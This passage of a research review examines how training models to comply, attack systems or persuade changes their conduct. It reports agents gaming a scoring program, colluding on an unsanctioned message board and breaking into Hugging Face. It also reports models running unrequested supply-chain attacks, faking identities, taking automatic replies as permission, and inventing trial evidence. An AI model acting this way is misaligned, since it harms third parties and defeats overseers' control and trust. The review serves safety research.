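A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model misbehaves every time after training. Google's Gemma-3-12B refused 2.5 percentage points more often after harmful training, but its shift for deception was 0.587. The models' deception rates before training were between 46% and 70%, so this is a rise of very roughly 18 to 32 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case because its refusals and seven of the eight behaviours barely changed, while its shift for deception was 0.425. A developer who checked only whether that model still refused would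 have missed the increase in deception.

These averages probably understate how much refusals can change, since a fall after one dataset can cancel a rise after another, and many of the questions give a model little reason to refuse. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Their results show that a model's conduct can get worse while its refusals remain. They didn't train any model only to comply, so they can't show whether removing refusals makes a model's conduct worse.

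### Models trained to answer everything

Developers make helpful-only models partly for testing, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. The company removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data, then trained the model with a reward for answering every question, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions.

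Before any further training, Wang and colleagues asked this model 44 open questions, and 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. These answers fell into a few narrow areas. About half recommended suicide, with instructions, in reply to a harmless question about a problem in the user's life. Most of the rest were either unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model did not show the general hostility of the insecure-code models.

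The worst area was worse than the 7% average suggests. Four of the 44 questions came from vulnerable users. If all the suicide recommendations were replies to those four, and each question was asked equally often, the model recommended suicide in more than a third of its replies to them.

The model did this without being asked, so the behaviour counts as a harmful disposition. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training probably caused it by generalising further than OpenAI intended. It closely resembles the context confusion that Bakman and colleagues found, described in the previous section. The model had learned to provide self-harm instructions to people who requested them, and it also provided them to people who were only unhappy. On this reading, compliance training can produce harmful behaviour in situations similar to the requests it covers without giving the model a general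 aim of doing harm.

Fine-tuning on bad advice had a much wider effect. The helpful-only model became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree and in nearly the same pattern as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training. The harmful answers in the new data therefore caused the misalignment in both models, and earlier safety training gave no real protection against it.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, a helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They suggest the starting point matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. If they are right, a developer who teaches an offensive skill by reinforcement learning takes a bigger risk by starting from a helpful-only model, at least where the scoring can reward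 bad conduct.

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless human answers also raised the helpful-only GPT-4o's misalignment score to as much as three times the original, though mostly because the model gave more of the same narrow kinds of bad answer. Wang and colleagues did not establish whether other helpful-only models have this weakness. One company's model is weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's training rewarded answering in every subject, which is a stronger intervention than leaving refusals out of training.

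### A military model that refused soldiers

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) treats refusals as a problem for military users. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that adapts models for military use. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI, and the main writer had 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic and common but also likely to make a model refuse, so the refusal rates are much higher than a soldier would see in everyday use.

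EdgeRunner made its 20-billion-parameter model by tuning OpenAI's general model, gpt-oss-20b, on military material. The tuned model refused 96.7% of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%. Each answered 3.0%. The military training barely changed the refusal rate, so it evidently did not teach the model that military questions are acceptable.

This contrasts surprisingly with the earlier experiments, in which 100 harmless examples were enough to make some models comply with more than half of a set of harmful requests. Models already differ widely in how readily they refuse before any tuning. Of the 31 public models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested, DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the veterans' questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. A second EdgeRunner model, made from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, answered 63.7%. The public models in the study don't include the Mistral original,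 so the tuning may have had no effect on that rate.

FitzGerald and colleagues then applied a separate edit, designed to remove refusals, to the finished 20B model. They tried it at many strengths and tested each result on ten military tests and seven general ones. The table shows four versions, with changes in test scores given relative to the unedited model. One of them, which they highlight, answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, 66.5 points more than before the edit, while its scores on the military tests fell by an average of 2%.

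| Version of the 20B model | Veterans' questions answered | Military tests | General tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Light edit | 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% | −6.9% |
| Highlighted edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Heavy edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

The most interesting column for this question is the last, TruthfulQA, one of the seven general tests, which uses multiple-choice questions built on popular misconceptions. The lightly edited model in the table answered about ten times as many of the veterans' questions as before, with no average drop in its military scores, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 6.9%. Edits weaker than this one, which left the answer rate between about 3% and 6%, caused no clear fall in TruthfulQA. Perhaps rejecting a tempting false answer draws on some of the same caution as refusing a request. The researchers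 read questions that only the unedited model got right and found no major trend in the mistakes.

TruthfulQA is also the closest thing to a test of conduct in the main results. FitzGerald and colleagues measured whether the model would answer and how accurate it was. They did not report asking it open questions like those Betley and colleagues used, or checking whether it would deceive its users or volunteer something harmful. The main results therefore don't rule out that the model had become hostile.

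### Removing refusals in one subject only

FitzGerald and colleagues consider such an edit a stopgap, because pushing the answer rate above 90% reduces accuracy too much. They would rather train a military model from scratch, leaving out the examples that teach it to refuse military questions but keeping other safety behaviour. The helpful-only GPT-4o is the most similar model that has been tested, and it did badly with vulnerable users. But OpenAI removed refusals on all topics, while the military plan is more selective.

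In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 billion parameters to stop refusing requests in one subject, then measured refusals in seven to see whether the effect spread. Training on cybersecurity cut the Mistral model's refusal rate in that subject from 67% to 6%. Its refusal rate for a separate, broader group of dangerous requests, which the researchers call "safety", also fell, from 94% to 64%, while the rates for the other five subjects changed much less. The Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 93% to 10% in cybersecurity, but only from 98% to 91% in safety.

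Removing refusals in the broader safety group weakened refusals in other subjects more. The Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 67% to 10% in cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% on a test of religious bias. Before the training, Mushtaq and colleagues had compared the model's internal activity across subjects. Cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, and safety overlapped with nearly everything, which matches the pattern of lost refusals. Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected subjects brought the cybersecurity rate back to 69.5%, but the bias rate only to 56.5%.

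They call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals and general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' dispositions changed. Permission to answer questions on one subject spread to related subjects. A model that an army has cleared to discuss cyberattacks may therefore also answer dangerous questions it was supposed to decline. Retraining it to refuse those questions would help, though perhaps not completely.

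### Other habits that change

Removing a model's refusals may change its behavior even on tasks that nobody would refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with versions that an outside developer had edited to remove refusals, an edit usually called "abliteration". Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted from identical briefings whether stocks would rise or fall. Each model made 5,400 predictions, covering 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks with five repetitions. The unedited models never refused, so any change was a side effect of the edit.

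The edited Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. When the models had to criticise their own predictions, the edited ones used fewer words of doubt, falling from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen. Stated confidence fell slightly in one edited model and rose in the other. None of the four models, edited or original, predicted the market with any skill.

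Fafuła is an independent researcher and his paper is a draft. The shift towards optimism was the only result that confirmed a prediction he had registered in advance, and he settled the list of doubt words after the experiment. Still, the optimism appeared in both models and among both large and medium-sized companies. It is a real change in disposition, though far from malice. An officer who asks an edited model whether an operation will succeed would still want to know about it.

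The method used to remove a model's refusals affects what else changes. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to make two small models comply with nearly all harmful requests, and found three different kinds of model. Some still judged the requests to be violations about as reliably as the originals did, but carried them out anyway. Others lost that judgement. One Llama version's score on a test of moral character fell from 87% to 35%, but its score on school mathematics also fell, from 77% to 2%, which looks more like general damage than a change in character. Another Llama version kept most of its abilities, but when asked about things that don't exist, it answered as if they were real 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. A little extra training cut this to 2% without bringing the refusals back, so a model can be honest about its limits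 and still carry out harmful requests.

Kabir and Tiganj ran each method once, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Other research on small models helps explain how a model can recognise harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity at the end of a user's instruction groups instructions by whether they are harmful, while slightly later activity groups them by whether the model will refuse. In one task, pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect to pushing it along the refusal direction, which is better evidence that the two are separate than the grouping alone.

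*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares refusal with moral judgement in an OLMo model. The internal direction that controls refusals had no detectable overlap with the one that controls moral judgements. Refusal seemed to depend on little more than a single signal of harm, while moral judgement drew on more of the model's knowledge. Unrelated directions could show a similarity as high as 0.41 by chance, so the measure could have missed a modest overlap.

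### What compliance training reaches

Training a model to comply first changes which requests it will help with, usually in more subjects than the developer chose. It can also weaken habits that resemble refusing. Correcting a false belief, admitting that a task is impossible and expressing doubt each weakened in at least one experiment. One guess is that they weakened because they all involve telling users something they may not want to hear, but nobody has tested this directly.

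The more serious change was in OpenAI's helpful-only model, which gave dangerous instructions to people who had not asked for them, though this was close to what its training had rewarded. Nothing in these experiments suggests that losing refusals, by itself, makes a model hostile to people in general or makes it want to control them. Broad hostility appeared when Wang and colleagues added bad advice to the training, whether or not the models had been safety-trained first. There is still little evidence about how models trained only to comply answer open-ended questions, and most of it comes from Betley and colleagues' comparison models and OpenAI's helpful-only model.

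## What happens to a model trained in cyber offence?

The models in the refusal experiments became more willing to discuss attacks, but nobody had trained them to carry one out. That takes considerable practical skill, because an attacker has to study an unfamiliar system, find a flaw, use it to get in, and often repeat the process several times before reaching anything valuable. An agency that wants a model to do this work needs to know whether the training also changes how the model behaves when nobody has ordered an attack.

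### Faulty code, bad advice and practice at attacking

Researchers have fine-tuned models on several kinds of security data, most of which does not teach a model to attack. The earlier experiments trained models to write insecure code or give bad security advice, betraying the people who asked for help. Neither kind of data teaches much about breaking into systems, and the bad advice mostly trains a model to be wrong about security.

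Capture-the-flag exercises teach students and professionals to attack computer systems. An organiser sets up a program or small network with a weakness and hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. A player who gets in can read the flag and submit it as proof. The organiser wants players to attack the target, which exists for that purpose, and a correct answer is an honest one. The high misalignment rates in models trained on faulty code and bad advice are therefore a poor guide to what training on these exercises would do.

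In these exercises, a captured flag shows that the player got in, but not that they used a permitted route, so a carelessly written scoring program can reward shortcuts, as it can in ordinary programming.

The ideal experiment would train a model in real offensive skill and then ask it open questions like those Betley and colleagues used. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment from 2026, though one may exist. In the closest study, OpenAI researchers trained the skill and measured it thoroughly, but did not test the model's values.

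### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how much harm a capable misuser could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one of this quality from scratch. They then trained the model further, as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

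To make the model willing to help with unsafe requests, the researchers rewarded it for complying until it refused almost none of them. Its score on a test of graduate-level science held up. They also trained the model to be more capable. For cyber offence, they gave it 264 capture-the-flag challenges at school and university level, covering subjects such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The model worked in a sealed computer with standard security-testing tools. It could also search the web, but the researchers blocked every site they could find with published solutions. They used one public set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

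The training barely helped, raising the score on professional challenges by less than the measurement uncertainty. OpenAI's o3, an older model that the company rated below its own "High" risk level for cyber offence, matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the five without hints, although the researchers expected that a security professional could complete them all.

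They tried other ways of drawing the skill out, such as training on successful attempts by a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also considered simple repetition, since a real attacker can keep trying. If *p* is the chance that one attempt solves a given challenge, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

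$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need roughly 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. With that many attempts, a model that solves a challenge only 1% of the time would solve it at least once with a probability of about 97%. Making 367 attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but it would probably expose an attacker on a live network. Whether the model has the capability therefore depends partly on which target the tester has in mind.

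Biology gave a different result. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the human expert baseline. Some of this gain was new skill, and some came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. In cyber offence, the released model had never refused the test questions, and browsing rarely helped. The maliciously fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, a little ahead of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on some tests and level with them on others. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. In cyber offence, they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

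The main results include no measure of disposition. The researchers did report that they saw no cheating with the web browser, but they had blocked the sites where cheating would have been easiest. OpenAI missed an opportunity to test disposition, because it already had the original model, a version trained only to comply, and versions trained for skill. Wang and colleagues at the same company had also published their tests of misalignment two months earlier. Still, finding no misalignment in the cyber model would not have settled much. Its skill hardly rose, so the experiment could not have shown what happens to a model that learns a lot about attacking.

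### Where the skill of newer models came from

Results on gpt-oss are a poor guide to the cyber skills of current models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

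The test was easier than attacking a well-run organisation. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, a year and a half earlier, none of the OpenAI models that Wallace and colleagues tried could complete an easy network without hints.

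OpenAI's publications only partly explain how its models gained their skill in cyber offence. Wallace and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as mishandling time limits, running slow commands, giving up on promising approaches and guessing. They attributed the small gains from cyber training partly to the extensive general training the model had already received in working as an agent. By that reasoning, a model that plans better and persists longer will become a better attacker even if no one teaches it new attacks. The training chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes diverse data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but does not give the share of cyber exercises. Help Net Security calls the Astra models general-purpose, which describes their intended use and leaves open what went into their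 training.

How the model gained its cyber skill affects how easily OpenAI could tell whether gaining it changed the model's values. If the skill came mostly from dedicated training on attack exercises, OpenAI could compare copies of the model saved before and after that training. If it came from general improvement, a copy without the skill would also be worse at almost everything else, so any difference in behaviour between the copies could have many causes.

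### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw, and no other, to capture a flag. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

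*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of access to OpenAI's records, which the company gave to three outside researchers, two from the testing nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. It reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face and got into its internal systems.

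The investigators concluded that the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. The agents had also misjudged the test, because OpenAI did not review how they got the flags when scoring them. They could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

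The agents' written reasoning shows little sign of hostility to Hugging Face or to people in general. Many helped other agents with no benefit to their own score, and some ruined their own chances of success in order to gather information for the group. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. When agents tried to hide what they had done, they were mostly hiding it from the scoring program or automatic security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people.

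The agents also wrote repeatedly that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all continued. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered warning a human, and none did. Their conduct was plainly harmful and nobody had asked for it, so in this report's terms it reflects a disposition, although one that appeared under unusual pressure. The motive the investigators describe is an extreme version of the score-seeking that coding experiments have produced on a small scale.

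The incident comes closer to a will to dominate in one respect. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and by the end the group had gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI system. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted access because it might help with the test, though an observer who saw only their actions might reasonably think they wanted control. The difference offers the system's owner little comfort, but it helps predict what the agents would do next. An agent that wants access in order to pass a test should lose interest once it has passed, unlike one that wants control for its own sake.

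The records behind these conclusions were too large to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught a number of errors by these agents and suspected that the agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the records they were summarising. The accounts of the attackers' good intentions may therefore be too generous. The researchers also did not examine whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

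### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

A model from Anthropic also did this. Later in July, AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times across several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. According to its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

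AISI then built a simulation to study such behaviour safely. The model received a hard security challenge that it had already failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of its actions, so nothing it did reached a real system. The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive the simulated developers.

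OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra from the same AISI evaluation, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It isn't clear why the two figures differ, so neither should be taken as the model's fixed rate. Small changes in the instructions can also change the rate greatly. When the researchers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the count in OpenAI's card fell from 60 to 2 in 500 runs.

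Astra's handling of permission is perhaps the most informative result. It often asked whether it could go ahead, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This resembles the earlier finding that reasoning models could justify complying to themselves by imagining a legitimate purpose. Astra evidently had some understanding that an attack needs authorisation, but it accepted very weak evidence that it had been given. OpenAI similarly describes misbehaviour in coding work as a mixture of eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

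### Better conduct in some tests, worse in others

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber offence, the company's highest level of concern. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved better than Sol, which is evidence against the idea that offensive skill steadily corrupts a model's values.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits system to steal a flag | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
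| Following improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misconduct in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the test in the top row from some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted an easier flag in a system the model was not supposed to attack. Astra left that system alone and captured the intended flag in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions throughout its training. Evidently, a model can become both more skilled and better behaved when its developer trains for both, at least in some settings.

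The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives a less favourable explanation. It argues that the improvement is enormous where a test resembles a known incident and modest elsewhere, which would fit a developer correcting individual failures without changing the underlying disposition. The AISI result supports this, since the model that left the planted flag alone still attacked other simulated targets. But the post's evidence is weaker than it appears. The post puts the improvement in realistic office work at two to three times, which is right when the model has instructions about asking for confirmation (bad outcomes in 8.0% of cases for Sol and 3.0% for Astra). Without those instructions, the rate fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% to 3.4%. The post also describes less serious coding misconduct as almost equally common in the two models, but OpenAI's card reports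 it in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research examined a near-final version and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. The same doubt applies to the AISI simulation, where Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no real system was involved, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

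### Why the incidents can't isolate a cause in training

The AISI figure counts completed attacks, so it combines inclination with skill:

$$\Pr(\text{completed attack}) = \Pr(\text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{completion} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, they would succeed in about 6% and 29% of runs, with no difference in disposition. AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that attempts rose too, but we can't tell by how much from the published percentages. Greater skill alone makes a model with a given bad habit more dangerous, and a tester who counts successful attacks will see that as worse behaviour.

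Comparing a model with its successor can't isolate the effect of cyber training. Astra differed from Sol in its pretraining data, its general ability and the training OpenAI designed to improve its conduct. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a third model, an internal research model that the investigators call highly persistent, and the rest ran on Sol. Persistence helps with almost any long task, including hacking, so it might have come from training unrelated to security. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had also been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily.

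The test itself contributed, because impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another route, large budgets gave some of them days to do so, and a shared system let them combine their discoveries. OpenAI had also switched off Sol's cyber safeguards for the evaluation. There is also a selection effect. Developers give their strongest models attack tools for hard security tasks, but don't often give those tools to models facing impossible tasks in other fields, such as accounting. Even if cheating under pressure is common in all long tasks, it will do the most visible damage in cyber tests.

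As far as the investigators understood, the internal model was not a helpful-only model or one that OpenAI had built to misbehave, so removing refusals probably does not explain most of the attack. The remaining explanations are some combination of general training, attack exercises, rewards that favoured cheating, and the circumstances of the test. According to OpenAI's presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If using them raised the agents' scores, training may have strengthened the habit, but the scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed did not include how the behaviour arose.

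METR has asked for investigations that go further and examine whether particular runs of reinforcement learning reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer could also run the earlier comparison of original, skill-trained and control copies inside a simulation like AISI's. Outsiders could not design that comparison for the model behind the Hugging Face attack from the published record because OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, removed some details of how it trained and used the model.

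## What happens to a model trained to persuade?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone through many kinds of training, so we can't tell from the published record which kind shaped their behavior. Experiments on persuasion are smaller but easier to interpret, because researchers rewarded models for changing a listener's mind and then compared them with the original models.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a typical setup. One model, the sender, argues for a claim drawn from online debates and similar sources. A second model, the receiver, states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Training changes only the sender, whose reward increases the further the receiver moves towards the claim.

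This training raised the average shift that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model also became more persuasive to a Mistral receiver that wasn't used in training, so it had learned more than how to exploit one receiver's weaknesses. Cheng and You classified the arguments that models used in this setting, and the most common ones relied on evidence, credibility and the importance of the issue. Their main results don't measure whether the evidence was true.

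### What a reward for changing beliefs pays for

Cheng and You based their setup on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the sender chooses what to reveal but never lies. For example, suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who reveals everything wins 30% of cases. She can do better by committing in advance to an investigation that produces an incriminating report on every guilty defendant and on three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating reports then appear in 60% of cases, and half of them concern guilty people, so the judge convicts in all of those cases despite knowing how the investigation works.

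The prosecutor has doubled her convictions, but the judge's average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The theory requires this of any rational listener who starts with accurate beliefs and understands how the sender chooses what to reveal:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{\text{after}}] = \mu_{\text{before}}$$

Here μ is the listener's belief. A sender can therefore raise the average belief only if the listener started with a mistaken belief or trusts the sender too much. If the reward is for the change in belief, the sender earns the same reward for the same change whether it corrects a mistaken belief with true evidence or exploits the listener's trust with invented evidence.

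### The prosecutor experiment

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model learns when it is rewarded for persuading. The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model in training plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. A larger model plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty.

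The prosecutor's instructions are to make a conviction as likely as possible and to be honest about what it presents. The juror's instructions warn that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but add that whatever it does reveal is always true. This makes the juror an easy target for a prosecutor that invents evidence. The reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third argument, and r_f is a score for presenting the answer in the right format. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the argument is true.

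Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, the smaller model's average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. The trained prosecutors therefore left the juror about 96% sure on average. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six.

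In one game, the 4-billion-parameter model prosecuted two men for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. It cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a public house, though the trial was held no later than 1913, before such video existed. It told the juror that the evidence now pushed the probability of guilt above 90%.

The researchers count that last remark as "belief coercion", one of 11 misaligned tactics on their list of 42. The average number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. This figure depends on which tactics they judge acceptable, and they accept appeals to fear or guilt, time pressure, and telling listeners what they already believe. The number of invented claims is a firmer measure because most cases can be decided by checking the evidence list. Another model did the counting. Human reviewers agreed with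 95% of its verdicts on the misaligned tactics in 30 games, but they were checking verdicts it had already given, which may have raised the agreement.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on two tasks from an earlier study. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change habits. Both models invented substantially more claims than before the courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled.

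### Why the model learned to invent evidence

Honest arguments also worked. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and measured how strongly each tactic was associated with the juror's final belief, controlling for case difficulty, prompt and model. Misrepresenting evidence, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also associated with higher belief in guilt. The researchers conclude that the reward allows training to favour whichever effective tactics are easiest to find.

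Inventing evidence may be easier to learn because each trial has a fixed list of true evidence. A prosecutor that has used all the helpful items can strengthen its case further only by arguing better or making something up. If one attempt at a case includes a false witness and the juror finds that version more convincing, training makes false witnesses more likely in later cases. The untrained model already invented about one claim per game, so training could reinforce an existing behavior.

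This happened without anyone writing malicious examples. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, stating a legitimate purpose in the prompt limited the damage because it explained the harmful answer. Here the prompt asks for honesty, but training often rewards answers that ignore that instruction, so it also rewards disobedience. The same happens when a model is rewarded for cheating on coding tasks after being told not to.

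### Deceit and error

A model may believe a false claim it makes, so the claim isn't necessarily a lie. To separate lies from mistakes, Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from models saved before, during and after training, then asked each saved model whether the claims were accurate. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the judge interrupted the model while it was playing the prosecutor, asked the question and required a truthful answer.

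The inventions produced late in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models got worse at recognising inventions as training went on and made more mistakes while playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the inventions were deceit and some were honest errors.

The first version of the test supports this better than the second. A model that calls a false claim true when nothing is at stake has probably made a mistake, but one that does so while playing the prosecutor may still be lying. The extra wrong answers in that role are therefore weak evidence of confusion.

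Ignorance doesn't fully explain why the models made things up. When the researchers also trained them to spot false claims, accuracy became nearly perfect, but the models used almost as many misaligned tactics as before.

### What reduced the misconduct

Wei and colleagues first tried describing all 42 tactics in the prompt and prohibiting the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this lowered the number of misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Fine-tuning on 614 clean games produced by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, lowered the number further. Once reinforcement learning rewarded only belief change, the models quickly went back to the prohibited tactics, sometimes listing the prohibitions in their written reasoning before violating them in the argument.

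Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic used in a game, so a tactic increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. After 200 training steps, misaligned tactics had fallen by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Coercion fell more than distortion of the evidence, possibly because the penalty counts each kind of tactic once, so further invented claims in the same game add no penalty.

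The penalised models also became less persuasive than the models trained on belief change alone. The average belief shift they produced grew by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different prompts, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain in skill came from prohibited tactics. Starting from the GPT-5.4-mini examples and then applying the penalty gave the best balance between persuasion and avoiding misaligned tactics. It reduced those tactics by 72% and 61%, while belief shifts grew by 31% and 49%.

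### Competing for customers, votes and attention

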